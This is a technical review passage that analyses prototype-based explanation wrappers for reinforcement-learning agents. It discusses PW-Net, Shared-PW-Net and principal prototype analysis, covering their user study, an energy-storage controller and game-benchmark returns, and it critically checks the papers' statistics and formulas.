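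Vamshi and Yang also tried VIPER, which imitates an agent with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on the state. It scored −92.36 on BipedalWalker and −423.22 on Lunar Lander, about as badly as k-means. They left out the three weaker methods for Acrobot and Humanoid Standup, saying these don't scale to states with many dimensions. That reason is odd for Acrobot, whose state has only six numbers.

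### The user study

Kenny and colleagues present their user study as their most important result. Participants calibrated their trust better and performed the task better with PW-Net than with standard interpretability methods or an unexplained black box. According to Vamshi and Yang, the human-picked prototypes helped users form an accurate mental model of the agent, so they could predict both its successes and its failures.

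Trust is well calibrated when a person relies on the agent where it does well and doubts it where it fails. Suppose three people rate the agent's safety from 1 to 5 in a mixture of scenes. Ana gives every scene a 4, and Ben gives every scene a 2. Only Carla's trust is calibrated, because she gives a 4 to the scenes the agent handles and a 2 to the ones where it crashes. Researchers who examined only the crashes could not tell Ben from Carla, so a study has to include familiar driving scenes as well as out-of-distribution ones.

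If people do better with PW-Net than with no explanation, this might be because any extra information makes them pay closer attention. Doing better with PW-Net than with standard explanation methods makes this less likely. The result is still relative, though, so people using PW-Net could be better calibrated than the other groups and still trust the agent too much.

Prototypes could help people predict failures in at least two ways. The similarity scores might reveal how the agent is reasoning, or the pictures might show what normal driving looks like. In the second case, a user who sees a red obstacle on the track, and no obstacle in any prototype, could guess that the agent is in trouble even if the scores meant nothing. Better predictions therefore show that an explanation is useful, but not that it is faithful to the agent's reasoning. An experimenter could separate the two possibilities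 by showing some users the same pictures with the scores shuffled. If they predicted failures as well as users who saw the real scores, the benefit would come from the pictures alone.

Failures are also much rarer in practice than in experiments. A user might, for example, raise a warning in 80% of scenes where the agent is about to fail and in 10% of safe scenes. If half the scenes end in failure, as in a later study by Vamshi and Yang with two groups of 25 people, eight out of nine warnings are correct. If the agent fails in only one scene out of a thousand, the user catches 80 of the 100 failures in 100,000 scenes but also raises 9,990 false alarms, so fewer than one warning in a hundred is correct. A supervisor would then probably start ignoring the explanations, however well they worked in the experiment. Supervisors also have to stay alert for hours and react within seconds, and comparing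 a scene with several pictures takes time.

The study is therefore decent evidence that prototypes can improve people's expectations about an agent. It does not show whether that makes supervision safer, which would require a test in which people can intervene and failures are rare.

### The energy-storage problem

A team at the East China University of Science and Technology and several partner institutions wrote the energy-storage paper, which shares no authors with Kenny and colleagues' paper. The simulated solar plant stores energy in a battery and as hydrogen. An electrolyser uses electricity to make the hydrogen, a tank holds it, and fuel cells turn it back into electricity. The operator makes money by storing energy when the price is low and selling it when the price is high.

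Each episode is one day, divided into 24 hourly steps. The agent observes four quantities: the current market price, the solar output, the battery's charge and the hydrogen level. The full state also records whether the electrolyser and the fuel cells are running. The agent then sets the power of the battery, the electrolyser and the fuel cells. Its reward for the hour is

r = 0.95 × price × P_sold − battery cost − hydrogen cost

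P_sold = P_solar + P_fuel cells − P_battery − P_electrolyser

The factor of 0.95 is there because the plant sells slightly below the market price to attract customers. P_battery is positive when the battery charges and negative when it discharges. For example, if the panels produce 2 units, the battery discharges 1 unit and the hydrogen equipment is off, the plant sells 3 units. At a price of 0.40, this brings in 0.95 × 0.40 × 3 = 1.14 before costs.

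The costs make timing important. Discharging a battery from 70% to empty wears it out more than discharging it from full to 30%, though the energy is the same. The hydrogen equipment costs money for every hour it runs and each time it starts or changes power.

Storing electricity as hydrogen also wastes a lot of energy. The electrolyser is 72.5% efficient and the fuel cells 60%, so only 0.725 × 0.6 = 43.5% of the electricity comes back. The electricity price therefore has to rise by a factor of 2.3 for storage to break even, excluding equipment costs. The tank loses 5% of its contents each hour, which raises the factor above 3 after six hours. A good policy should use hydrogen sparingly.

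### Four outputs and four invented states

The original agent has three controls. The wrapped agent has four outputs because it treats charging and discharging the battery separately. Each output has one projection network and one prototype. The designers invented the prototype states using common sense about the energy market. In the state for charging, the price is low, the sun is strong and the battery is empty. The state for discharging reverses these conditions and adds an empty hydrogen tank.

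The empty tank in the discharging state makes sense because it leaves the battery as the only source of energy to sell. If the tank were full, running the fuel cells would be just as reasonable as discharging the battery, and the example would illustrate two actions at once. The designers made the prototypes for the electrolyser and the fuel cells in a similar way.

The researchers trained the original agent with PPO on hourly records of solar output and prices. They then recorded its decisions and trained the four projection networks to imitate them.

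The designers write that they "intentionally seek some divergence" from the original agent so that the network learns a policy based on the prototypes. But they trained it with the usual imitation loss, so nothing steers the remaining divergence towards higher profit.

### What the wrapped controller earned

The researchers tested four versions of the plant. They ran five trials of 30 simulations for each method, and the ± figures are standard errors over the five trials.

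| Version of the plant | Original agent | PW-Net design | k-means | PW-Net design, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery and hydrogen, with costs | 12.42 | 7.43 ± 3.25 | −98.36 ± 67.68 | 4.92 |
| Battery and hydrogen, no costs | 24.44 | 23.63 ± 1.01 | 14.72 ± 3.46 | 4.97 |
| Battery only, with costs | 14.70 | 15.69 ± 0.78 | 13.94 ± 0.72 | 3.17 |
| Hydrogen only, with costs | 7.66 | 7.48 ± 0.67 | 9.38 ± 3.49 | 0.13 |

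The top row matters most because it includes all the equipment and all the costs. In that row, the wrapped agent earned 40% less than the original, but the uncertainty is very large. With five trials and a standard error of 3.25, the 95% confidence interval for its average earnings runs from about −1.6 to 16.5, so the true average could be a small loss or more than the original agent earned. The energy-storage paper says the wrapper achieves "optimal performance" in this version, but that is true only in comparison with the other interpretable methods. In the other three rows, the differences between the wrapped and original agents are small enough to be due to chance.

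The drop may occur because similarity scores are always positive. If the electrolyser and the fuel cells each have one prototype with a positive weight, the head never outputs a command to switch either off completely. Running costs would then add up every hour, and the simulation doesn't allow both devices to run at once. This would explain why the loss is only 3% when equipment is free. However, the hydrogen-only plant is evidence against this explanation, because it has the same costs and lost only 2%.

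The squared errors are probably harmless in the battery-only plant, though they are large for a battery that holds one unit of energy. In any given hour, the charge level limits how much the battery can absorb or release. The range from the strongest possible discharge to the strongest possible charge is at most about 1.11 units, so the squared difference between two feasible actions can't exceed 1.23. Since the reported error is 3.17, the researchers must have compared the raw outputs, before the simulation limited them to what the battery could do. Oversized commands increase the error without changing what the battery does, which fits the wrapped agent's good return in this plant.

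The version of PW-Net* in this study did much worse, with average returns between about −5,000 and −7,700. These losses are hundreds of times larger than the original controller's positive returns, so this version is broken and can't be used to test whether people choose better prototypes than an algorithm. In the hydrogen-only plant, k-means even had a higher average return than the wrapped agent, though with a large error.

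The units of the returns are also unclear. In a later comparison of the same four plants, the energy-storage paper gives the pretrained agents' rewards as 151.84, 182.88, 336.60 and −32.17. These figures put the plants in a different order, and the hydrogen-only plant now loses money. The paper doesn't reconcile the two sets of figures. Comparisons within the table above are still meaningful, but its returns aren't a reliable forecast of profit.

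### What an operator learns from the prototypes

Earlier work on energy systems explained such agents with Shapley values, which estimate how much each input contributed to a decision. An operator might learn that the price mattered most this hour and the battery's charge came second. Prototypes explain a decision by comparing the current situation to a similar one. For example, the plant is discharging because the present hour resembles one with a high price, no sun and a full battery. This is closer to how an operator would justify the decision to a colleague.

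It also lets the operator challenge a score. If the display shows a strong match with the discharging prototype while the price is low and the battery is nearly empty, the operator can see at once that the score is wrong, because the inputs are four familiar quantities. A mismatch between two images of a race track is much harder to spot.

The explanation is weaker when the reason for an action lies in the future. Storing energy only pays if the price rises later, but the state contains neither the time of day nor a price forecast. The agent can only infer future prices from current conditions, and the prototypes are limited to the same information. From "This looks like a good moment to charge", the operator can't learn when the agent predicts it will sell, or whether it predicts a sale at all.

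Decisions in the middle of the range are also hard to interpret. If the price is average and the battery half full, the charging score might be 0.4 and the discharging score 0.9, so the battery discharges at the difference, 0.5 units. An operator can follow the subtraction but can't easily judge whether 0.5 is sensible, because neither prototype closely resembles the current situation. The researchers gave worked examples of such decisions but did not test the explanations on operators.

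### Choosing prototypes from pictures and from numbers

Picking a prototype from recorded frames, as in Car Racing, requires no knowledge of the network, and the chosen state is one the agent encountered. But the person choosing can't control what else is in the frame. The best example of a left-hand bend may also show a fast car close to the inside edge, and the score may depend on the bend or on the car's speed and position.

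The energy designers, by contrast, could set every quantity separately, as they did with the empty hydrogen tank, so nothing was in the example by accident. But they risked inventing a state that rarely or never occurs. A designer could reduce this risk by using the closest real hour in the records instead.

Writing prototypes by hand works for the energy plant because it has few quantities, each with an obvious meaning. It wouldn't work for Humanoid Standup, which describes a body with hundreds of values and has 17 continuous controls. Nobody could write down a typical "bend the left knee" state from scratch, and even an engineer would struggle to recognise one in the recording from its numbers. A drawing of the body would help, so explanations for such tasks may need pictures even though the agent never sees them.

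For Humanoid Standup and Acrobot, Vamshi and Yang say they gave PW-Net average states as prototypes, one for each class of action, though elsewhere in the paper they say they used the recorded samples closest to an ideal action. An average can be a poor example. If a robot makes the same correction when it leans left with one foot forward and when it leans right with the other forward, the average is a robot standing upright with its feet together, which needs no correction. Vamshi and Yang themselves criticise averages as often being "statistically central but semantically uninformative".

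Yet PW-Net matched the original agent's return in both environments. The projections can apparently learn to imitate the agent from prototypes that mean little to a person. A good return is therefore not evidence that the prototypes are good explanations, and designers need to ask people to find out whether they understand the prototypes.

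## Shared-PW-Net: learning the prototypes

PW-Net needs a person to pick the prototype states and set the weights that connect them to the controls. Borzillo and colleagues built Shared-PW-Net to learn both from the recording. Its reward is about the same as the original agent's in Car Racing and at least as high in Pong. But the prototypes have no names, and some are used for two actions at once.

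### A shared pool

The encoder stays frozen and the new head still learns by imitation. A single projection network φ replaces PW-Net's separate ones, so the current state becomes one vector, z′ = φ(z), and the head compares that vector with every prototype. Two views therefore have only one distance between them, whereas in PW-Net they can be similar for steering and different for braking.

The prototypes are M vectors in the projected space, learned by gradient descent and shared by all N actions. Each action has K slots, and each slot ends up with one prototype. A slot's score is the similarity between z′ and the slot's prototype, computed with PW-Net's formula. A trainable weight matrix combines the slot scores into actions. Since the scores are always positive, steering left requires a negative weight on some slot, which the head has to learn from the recording.

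Borzillo and colleagues show the result for a Car Racing head with six prototypes and three slots per action:

| Action | p1 | p2 | p3 | p4 | p5 | p6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | – | – | – | slot 2 | slot 3 | slot 1 |
| Accelerate | slot 2 | – | slot 1 | – | – | slot 3 |
| Brake | – | slot 2 | – | slot 1 | slot 3 | – |

Inside the network, each slot is a row of six numbers, one per prototype. The row for the first steering slot is (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1), which selects p6. With nine slots and six prototypes, some slots must share a prototype, and here p4, p5 and p6 each appear under two actions.

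### How a slot settles on one prototype

The shared pool of prototypes comes from image classification. An earlier network, ProtoPNet, gives each bird species its own prototypes, even though many species share features such as yellow feathers. Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2021) introduced ProtoPool in *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment* so that species could share prototypes. ProtoPool reached 80.3% accuracy on 200 species with 202 prototypes, while ProtoPNet reached 79.5% with 1,655 and the same type of encoder.

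ProtoPool is useful in a driving game because it learns which prototype belongs in which slot. Reducing the number of prototypes is little reason to share them there, since PW-Net uses only four.

That is awkward for gradient descent, which works by small adjustments, while swapping one prototype for another is a jump. ProtoPool's answer is to start with a blend. Each slot has a trainable number qᵢ for every prototype i in the pool, and the Gumbel-Softmax function turns these numbers into shares that add up to 1:

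yᵢ = exp((qᵢ + ηᵢ) / τ) / Σₘ exp((qₘ + ηₘ) / τ)

Here ηᵢ is noise drawn afresh each time from a Gumbel distribution, and τ is the temperature. During training, the slot's score is the average of all the similarity scores, weighted by these shares.

For a pool of three prototypes with q = (1.0, 0.6, 0.2) and no noise, the shares at τ = 1 are 0.47, 0.32 and 0.21, so the slot mixes all three prototypes. At τ = 0.1 the shares are 0.98, 0.02 and almost 0, and at τ = 0.001 the first prototype fills the whole slot. Borzillo and colleagues lower the temperature from 1 to 0.001 over 30 epochs (passes over the recording), so each slot gradually changes from a mixture to a single prototype.

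The noise sometimes gives other prototypes the largest share, so training can try them before the slot settles on one. With these values of q, the first prototype gets the largest share in only 47% of draws, whatever the temperature. Lowering τ therefore concentrates each draw on a single prototype without making the draws agree on which one. For the slot to settle, training also has to push the values of q apart. There is some reason to expect this, since a slot that keeps switching prototypes can't contribute a consistent action.

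Two slots of the same action could still settle on the same prototype and waste one of them. An extra term in the loss discourages this:

L_orth = Σᵢ<ⱼ ⟨qᵢ, qⱼ⟩ / (‖qᵢ‖ ‖qⱼ‖)

Here qᵢ is the whole row of shares in slot i, and the sum runs over pairs of slots within one action. Two slots that both hold the second of three prototypes, (0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0), add 1 to the loss. Two slots that hold different prototypes add nothing, and a pair that has only partly settled, such as (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.2, 0.8, 0), adds 0.47. The loss does not penalize sharing a prototype across actions, so p6 can serve both steering and acceleration.

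Rymarczyk and colleagues tested what the orthogonality term and Gumbel-Softmax each contribute by removing them. On photographs of 196 car models, the full network reached 88.9% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 86.8% without the orthogonality term, to 64.5% with ordinary softmax in place of Gumbel-Softmax, and to 30.8% with both changes. Part of the drop with ordinary softmax may come from their test procedure, which rounds every share above 0.5 up to 1 and sets the rest to 0. A slot split 0.47, 0.32 and 0.21 would be left with no prototype. Borzillo and colleagues did not repeat these removals on Car Racing or Pong, so the evidence for the two parts comes from photographs.

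### Starting points and real examples

The prototypes can start as random vectors, but Borzillo and colleagues also propose initialising them with k-means. For each action, they collect the states in which the original agent took it, group them into K clusters, and use the cluster centres as the first prototypes. In Car Racing, all three controls have a value in every frame, so for each control they collect only the states where its absolute value is above its mean.

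This filter may let nearly everything through for steering. If the mean includes the sign, left and right turns cancel out, leaving a mean close to zero that almost any steering exceeds. The method also produces K × N centres and keeps the first M. In Car Racing, with two slots, six prototypes use all six centres. Four prototypes leave out the last two, so if the centres are in the order steering, acceleration, braking, no prototype starts from a braking state. In Pong, with six actions, three slots and eight prototypes, the first eight of the 18 centres cover only three actions. Training can still move the prototypes to where they are needed.

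A prototype learned by gradient descent is a vector with no corresponding picture. Prototype projection, which is unrelated to the projection network φ, replaces each learned vector with the nearest projected state from the recording. The user then sees that state. ProtoPNet does the same with patches of bird photographs. Borzillo and colleagues train the prototypes without this step for ten epochs, then apply it every two epochs.

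Between projection steps, the prototype vector drifts away from its state's projection, which also changes because φ is still training. This can't happen in PW-Net, where each prototype is always the current projection of one fixed state. The state shown for a learned prototype represents it exactly only if training ends with a projection step.

### Equal returns from different actions

The table gives the results of Borzillo and colleagues over 15 seeds of 30 episodes each, with standard deviations across seeds. PW-Net* and PW-Net** are simpler ways of learning the prototypes, explained below.

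| Agent | Car Racing return | Pong return | Car Racing action error (mean squared) | Pong action agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 218.41 ± 3.00 | 11.94 ± 0.16 | – | – |
| Shared-PW-Net | 219.35 ± 0.41 | 13.03 ± 0.74 | 0.44 ± 0.03 | 88.08% |
| PW-Net | 218.57 ± 0.08 | 10.72 ± 0.26 | 0.06 ± 0.00 | 88.93% |
| PW-Net* | 112.05 ± 0.30 | 8.85 ± 1.69 | 343.80 ± 11.4 | 84.84% |
| PW-Net** | 111.97 ± 0.35 | 9.97 ± 0.84 | 2.88 ± 0.15 | 81.73% |

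In Car Racing, Shared-PW-Net and PW-Net score within a point of each other and of the original agent, but Shared-PW-Net's action error is seven times PW-Net's. Taking square roots, its commands are typically off by about 0.66, compared with 0.24 for PW-Net. A steering error of 0.66 on every frame would put the car on the grass, so much of the error presumably occurs where it does little harm. Some of it may come from the gas pedal. ReLU has no upper limit, so the head can output more than full throttle, which adds to the error even though the simulator presumably caps the command.

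The same paper has a more striking case, in a comparison of different pool sizes:

| Prototypes and slots per action | Return, random start | Error, random start | Return, k-means start | Error, k-means start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 2 | 211.48 ± 5.85 | 4.14 ± 2.63 | 219.20 ± 0.40 | 0.78 ± 0.16 |
| 6 and 2 | 219.05 ± 0.31 | 0.49 ± 0.07 | 219.35 ± 0.41 | 0.44 ± 0.03 |
| 6 and 3 | 218.86 ± 0.33 | 0.64 ± 0.25 | 219.05 ± 0.28 | 0.50 ± 0.08 |
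| 8 and 3 | 214.30 ± 4.88 | 2.77 ± 2.19 | 219.09 ± 0.40 | 0.45 ± 0.06 |

With four prototypes and a random start, the average error is 4.14, worse than PW-Net**'s 2.88, yet the return is nearly twice as high as PW-Net**'s. A few lucky seeds can't explain this. At least one seed must have had an error of 4.14 or more, and because the return's standard deviation over 15 seeds is 5.85, no seed can have had an average return below about 190. So a driver can copy the original less accurately than another driver and still score nearly twice as much, because the score depends on which commands are wrong and when.

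The Pong results are similar. PW-Net agrees with the original agent slightly more often than Shared-PW-Net does but scores 2.3 points lower. PW-Net** agrees less often than PW-Net* but scores about a point higher.

Shared-PW-Net's apparent win over the original agent in Pong is partly a matter of selection. The 13.03 is the best of eight configurations, and Borzillo and colleagues chose it from the same results they report. The eight average 12.48, about half a point above the original agent, and seven of them are above it. There may be a small real gain, but nothing like a full point. (In their text they credit the best result to eight prototypes with two slots, while in their table it belongs to eight with three.)

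Imitation training doesn't distinguish harmless errors from costly ones, because its loss doesn't include reward. Borzillo and colleagues suggest dropping imitation in future work. *This State Looks Like That* goes in this direction with ProtoSAC, a version of the reinforcement-learning algorithm SAC (soft actor-critic) whose actions are a similarity-weighted mixture over learned prototypes. ProtoSAC matches ordinary SAC on continuous control tasks, but it requires training a new agent, so it doesn't help someone who wants to explain an agent they already have.

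### Why simpler ways of learning prototypes fail

The PW-Net* that Borzillo and colleagues tested replaces its learned prototypes with recorded states only once, at the end of training. PW-Net** is the same network but does so every two epochs, like Shared-PW-Net.

The late replacement probably explains PW-Net*'s large error. During training, the output weights adapt to prototypes that can lie anywhere, but all the prototypes are then replaced at once. Suppose this increases a state's squared distance from a prototype from 0.01 to 1. Its score drops from 4.6 to 0.7. If the learned weight on that score is 5, the command changes by almost 20, which is close to the square root of PW-Net*'s error of 343.80, about 18.5. In PW-Net**, the weights can readjust after each replacement, and the error is 119 times smaller.

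The return did not improve, though. In Car Racing, the two networks' returns are within 0.1 points of each other, and each varies by only about 0.3 across seeds. Since the outputs differ that much but the returns don't, both cars may be using the same crude behaviour, such as holding a control at its limit.

Borzillo and colleagues conclude that Shared-PW-Net succeeds where these two fail because of its slot assignment and its k-means start, and that both are fundamental. But with six prototypes in Car Racing, a random start lowers the score by at most 0.3 points. The k-means start does prevent poor results with four and eight prototypes, so it makes training more dependable, but it doesn't explain the gap between 219 and 112. In Pong, it did better in two configurations and worse in the other two. The slot assignment is therefore the more likely cause. If a prototype lands on an unhelpful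 state, Shared-PW-Net can assign the action another one from the pool while the temperature is still high.

Simple clustering can work very well for image classification. In *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training*, Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues (2023) kept a trained image classifier's encoder, ran k-means on the encoded training images of each class, and gave each new image the class of its nearest cluster centre. This matched the original classifier's accuracy on several datasets, without a projection network or further training of the encoder. For game-playing agents, by contrast, the k-means wrappers failed badly.

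The encoder probably explains the difference. Gautam and colleagues expect their method to work if the original network already separates the classes, which training a classifier tends to achieve. An agent's encoder is less likely to separate states by action. In Pong, a ball slightly above the paddle and one slightly below it require opposite moves, though the two screens are almost identical. The "up" states and the "down" states both include balls all over the screen, so their cluster centres could nearly coincide. Shared-PW-Net also begins with k-means, but it then trains φ to enlarge the differences that affect the action.

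The name PW-Net* is confusing because Borzillo and colleagues define it differently from Vamshi and Yang. The name goes back to Kenny and colleagues, whose published code has a separate script for it. Vamshi and Yang describe a network that learns its prototypes with two additional loss terms, one pulling states of the same class together and one pushing different classes apart. Borzillo and colleagues mention neither term. In Car Racing, PW-Net* returned 112.05 for Borzillo and colleagues but −10.23 for Vamshi and Yang. Different scoring can't explain this gap, because the original agent gets nearly the same return in both papers.

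Those extra terms suit Pong, where the agent takes one action at a time. A car often steers and accelerates in the same frame, and a loss that labels the frame "accelerate" would push it away from the steering prototypes. This could be why the two papers report similar scores for PW-Net* in Pong (8.85 and 8.64) but very different ones in Car Racing. In any case, a claim of improvement over PW-Net* means little unless it specifies which definition of PW-Net* was used.

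### One picture for two actions

Borzillo and colleagues interpret p4 and p5 in the six-prototype head shown earlier as right-hand bends and p6 as a left-hand bend. They describe the acceleration prototypes, p1, p3 and p6, as road that is straight or has no pronounced curves. The braking prototypes are p2, p4 and p5, which they take to mean that the car slows when it approaches a curve.

So p6 is a left turn in one row and nearly straight road in another. It may well show a gentle left bend, which would make both descriptions fair. But a user could just as easily conclude that this car brakes for right-hand bends and speeds up through left-hand ones. Nobody chose these states to illustrate anything, and people named them after training by looking at the pictures. With six pictures and nine slots, it is fairly easy to find an explanation that fits.

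Some invented numbers show what sharing does to a single decision. Let the current view score 1.8 against p6, 0.9 against p3, 0.5 against p1, 0.2 against p4 and 0.1 against p5. Let the steering weights be −1 for p6 and 0.8 for p4 and p5, and let all the gas weights be 0.2. Then

steering = tanh(−1.80 + 0.16 + 0.08) = tanh(−1.56) ≈ −0.92

gas = 0.18 + 0.10 + 0.36 = 0.64

The match with prototype p6 supplies nearly all of the steering and more than half of the gas. Using one prototype for both actions is fairly natural in driving, since one scene often calls for two actions, and it gives the user fewer pictures to learn. PW-Net would need one picture for the bend and another for the open road.

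Shared-PW-Net's single score of 1.8 doesn't show the user what the match consists of. In PW-Net, "left turn" and "accelerate" have their own projections, so the bend can raise one score and the clear road the other, whereas Shared-PW-Net uses one score for both. If the same bend appeared with an obstacle beyond it, a sensible driver would keep steering but ease off the accelerator. However, p6 can't lower its contribution to one action without lowering its contribution to the other. The other prototypes would have to make up the difference, which would make the explanation harder to read.

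Borzillo and colleagues did no user study, so it is still unknown whether shared prototypes help or mislead people. In Rymarczyk and colleagues' user study of ProtoPool, 40 people rated how salient the highlighted image features were. The average rating was 3.66 out of 5 with ProtoPool's special similarity function, which favours prototypes that match only a small area of an image, and 2.85 without it. Shared-PW-Net compares whole states and doesn't use that function. The participants also rated one highlighted feature at a time, so their ratings don't measure the effect of sharing. Researchers could test that directly with little effort by showing people p6, telling them that the current view matches it, and asking what the car will do with the gas.

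## Principal prototype analysis: choosing prototypes from the agent's own states

Shared-PW-Net learns its prototypes while it learns to imitate the agent. Vamshi and Yang's method, principal prototype analysis, chooses the prototypes first. It trains a small network to pick one recorded state for each type of action, and an ordinary PW-Net then uses those states as its fixed prototypes. Vamshi and Yang separated the two stages because PW-Net*, which learns everything at once, had performed poorly.

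In all six test environments, the wrapped agent scores about as well as the original or better, so designers can maintain the return without picking prototypes by hand. There is much less evidence that the automatically chosen prototypes explain the agent well.

### Sorting states by their dominant control

The search for prototypes needs a class for every recorded state. In Pong, the class is the action the agent chose. A walking robot sets all its motors at once, so Vamshi and Yang have to construct classes for it. They take the absolute value of each control, apply a sigmoid (a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1) and assign the state to the control with the largest result. The sigmoid doesn't affect which control is selected, because it keeps numbers in the same order.

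BipedalWalker has four controls, one for each hip and knee. The actions (0.2, −0.9, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.9, 0.4, 0.1) both belong to the second class because their second entry is the largest in absolute value, even though they turn that motor in opposite directions. Car Racing avoids this problem because Vamshi and Yang split steering into left and right beforehand, giving four classes: accelerate, brake, left and right. They describe no such split for BipedalWalker or for the 17 controls of Humanoid Standup.

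They argue that the classes only need to capture the agent's main types of behaviour, without small differences in direction. But direction matters for a leg, since swinging a thigh forward and pushing it back are the two halves of a step. A single prototype for the hip has to represent both. If it shows the forward swing, the user gets a misleading example whenever the hip pushes back.

Merging the directions should also cause trouble in the PW-Net head, where a control with one prototype and a fixed weight can only move one way. A walker whose hips could only push forward would soon fall over, yet the wrapped walker scored 312.10, almost exactly as much as the original. The head that Vamshi and Yang ran must therefore differ from their equations. Perhaps each joint has several prototypes, or training can change the output weights.

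Some controls may have no prototype. For example, if one of the humanoid's 17 motors never works harder than all the others, its class is empty. Vamshi and Yang don't report how many states fall into each class.

Giving every motor two classes, one per direction, would fix the problem with signs, but the humanoid would then need 34 prototypes. ProtoSAC, the agent in *This State Looks Like That*, needs no classes because each of its prototypes has a probability distribution over continuous actions.

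### Locally flat patches

The labelled states are used to train a small network h, which turns each z of around 100 numbers into a vector of 50. The network has one linear layer, a normalisation step and ReLU. Its training objective is the sum of two losses, one to preserve the geometry of the states and one to separate the actions.

The geometric loss relies on the manifold hypothesis. A driving agent's situation varies in only a few ways, such as the car's speed and the shape of the road, so the agent never produces most of the possible combinations of 100 numbers. The encoded states should therefore lie on a thin, curved surface inside the larger space. Small regions of this surface are nearly flat, so a collection of flat patches can approximate it.

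To build a patch, the algorithm starts with a state from a batch of 128 and its two nearest neighbours, then tries to add the next neighbour. PCA (principal component analysis) finds the directions in which the points spread out most, and the three strongest define the patch. If the patch still reproduces every point with a quality above 90%, the new neighbour stays. Otherwise the algorithm drops it and tries the next one. Any four points fit exactly into three dimensions, so the fifth point is the first that can fail.

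The patches supply two distances for each pair of states. Take a perpendicular line from state i to the patch of state j. Its length is the orthogonal distance o, and the distance from its foot to state j is the in-patch distance p. The similarity is

s′(zᵢ, zⱼ) = 1 / (1 + o²)^Nα × 1 / (1 + p)^Nβ

with Nα = 4 and Nβ = 0.5. Swapping i and j gives a second value, and s is the average of the two. The loss then compares the actual distance between the two states with a target distance based on s:

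L_manifold = Σᵢⱼ (δ (1 − s(zᵢ, zⱼ)) − ‖h(zᵢ) − h(zⱼ)‖)²

With δ = 2, completely dissimilar states should end up 2 apart and identical ones at the same point.

To see the effect in two dimensions, let state Z lie at (0, 0) and let every patch be a horizontal line, so that both directions of the comparison agree.

| State | Distance from Z | o | p | Similarity s | Target distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
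| A, at (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| B, at (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.41 | 1.18 |
| C, at (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.58 | 0.85 |

A and B start equally far from Z, but training pulls A closer and pushes B away. C starts four times as far from Z as B does, yet its target distance is smaller than B's. In a driving game, A and C might be later moments in the same long bend as Z, while B might be a moment on a different stretch of road.

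Bhatnagar and Ahuja (2024), in *Piecewise-Linear Manifolds for Deep Metric Learning*, developed the patches, the two-part similarity and the loss for finding similar photographs. Vamshi and Yang use the same values for m (the patch dimension, 3), the 90% threshold, δ and both exponents, but their reference list omits that paper.

Bhatnagar and Ahuja needed the patches because their photographs had no labels. On pictures of birds, they measured purity, or how often points grouped together belonged to the same species. It was 0.67 for patches and 0.38 for k-means clusters. Vamshi and Yang already have an action label for every state, so it is less clear what the patches add. The two losses can also conflict. If two nearly identical Pong screens require opposite moves but lie in the same patch, the geometric loss pulls them together while the other loss pushes them apart. Nobody has published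 the purity of such patches for an agent's states, though it could be calculated from the recording.

Vamshi and Yang also don't describe two precautions that Bhatnagar and Ahuja take. The first is to build the patches from a slowly changing copy of the network, because training was unstable when the patches changed as fast as the network. The second is to fill each batch with a few random points and their nearest neighbours, because a purely random batch contains too few real neighbours to form good patches. Vamshi and Yang's patches may therefore join states that are merely the closest in a random sample of 128.

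Another change is that Bhatnagar and Ahuja use o/2 where Vamshi and Yang use o², so very small steps off the patch are only lightly penalized. At a distance of 0.1, a state off the patch has a similarity of 0.96 and a state within it 0.95, although the state within the patch is supposed to score higher. The difference is tiny, and the intended order returns above a distance of about 0.12.

### A proxy for each class

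The geometric loss ignores actions. To bring them in, Vamshi and Yang use the Proxy-Anchor loss, another method from image retrieval. Each class gets a proxy, which is a trainable point in the 50-dimensional space. States should gather around the proxy of their own class and keep away from the others. With d as the distance from a state to the proxy, the loss has two parts for each proxy:

own = log(1 + Σ exp(κ (d − μ))), summed over states of the same class

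other = log(1 + Σ exp(−κ (d − μ))), summed over all other states

L_PA is the average of the first part over the classes present in the batch plus the average of the second part over all classes. The margin μ sets how close is close enough, and κ sets how strongly the loss concentrates on difficult states. For example, with κ = 10 and μ = 0.1, two states of the right class at distances of 0.2 and 1.0 contribute exp(1) ≈ 2.7 and exp(9) ≈ 8,100 to the sum, so nearly all the pull acts on the distant state.

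Vamshi and Yang print these formulas with the opposite signs. In their version, a state of the right class adds 0.31 to the loss at a distance of 0.2 and almost nothing at 1.0, so training would drive states away from their own proxy. The usual Proxy-Anchor loss uses a similarity, which rises as points get closer, and they seem to have replaced it with a distance without changing the signs. Their text describes the correct behaviour, so the mistake is probably in the paper and not in the code. The returns can't confirm this, because PW-Net can imitate an agent well even with poor prototypes.

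Each class in fact has two copies of its proxy, which start at the same random point. Gradient descent moves the first copy, θq. The second copy follows slowly:

θm ← γ θm + (1 − γ) θq

With γ = 0.99, each update moves θm one hundredth of the way towards θq, so a single unusual batch hardly changes θm. Vamshi and Yang's description suggests one update per epoch, but then the random starting point would still have a weight of 13% in θm after the 200 epochs of training, or 82% with γ = 0.999. So they presumably update θm after every batch.

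When training ends, the recorded state nearest to each θm becomes the prototype for its class, so every prototype is a state the agent encountered. It is also likely to be a typical state, because every state in the class influences the proxy, whereas a person might pick an unusually clear example. Typical prototypes are a drawback if PW-Net's projections are linear, because linear projections work better with extreme examples.

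The network h is not used again. PW-Net trains its own projections from scratch and uses them to compute the similarity scores. The geometry from the first stage therefore determines which pictures the user sees, but not how PW-Net scores their similarity to the current state. Two states could lie in the same flat patch during the search and still get very different scores in the finished agent.

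### Returns in six environments

The table adds the new method's returns to the earlier results for the other agents.

| Environment | Principal prototypes | PW-Net | Original agent | k-means | VIPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Racing | 220.91 ± 0.85 | 220.72 ± 0.34 | 219.56 ± 0.85 | −1.56 | – |
| Pong | 14.96 ± 0.45 | 10.72 ± 0.26 | 12.07 ± 0.39 | −19.47 | – |
| BipedalWalker | 312.10 ± 0.17 | 308.27 ± 3.41 | 312.32 ± 0.21 | −105.68 | −92.36 |
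| Lunar Lander | 218.01 ± 1.47 | 216.38 ± 1.69 | 214.75 ± 1.08 | −423.41 | −423.22 |
| Acrobot | −83.12 ± 2.39 | −84.67 ± 2.42 | −85.54 ± 3.37 | – | – |
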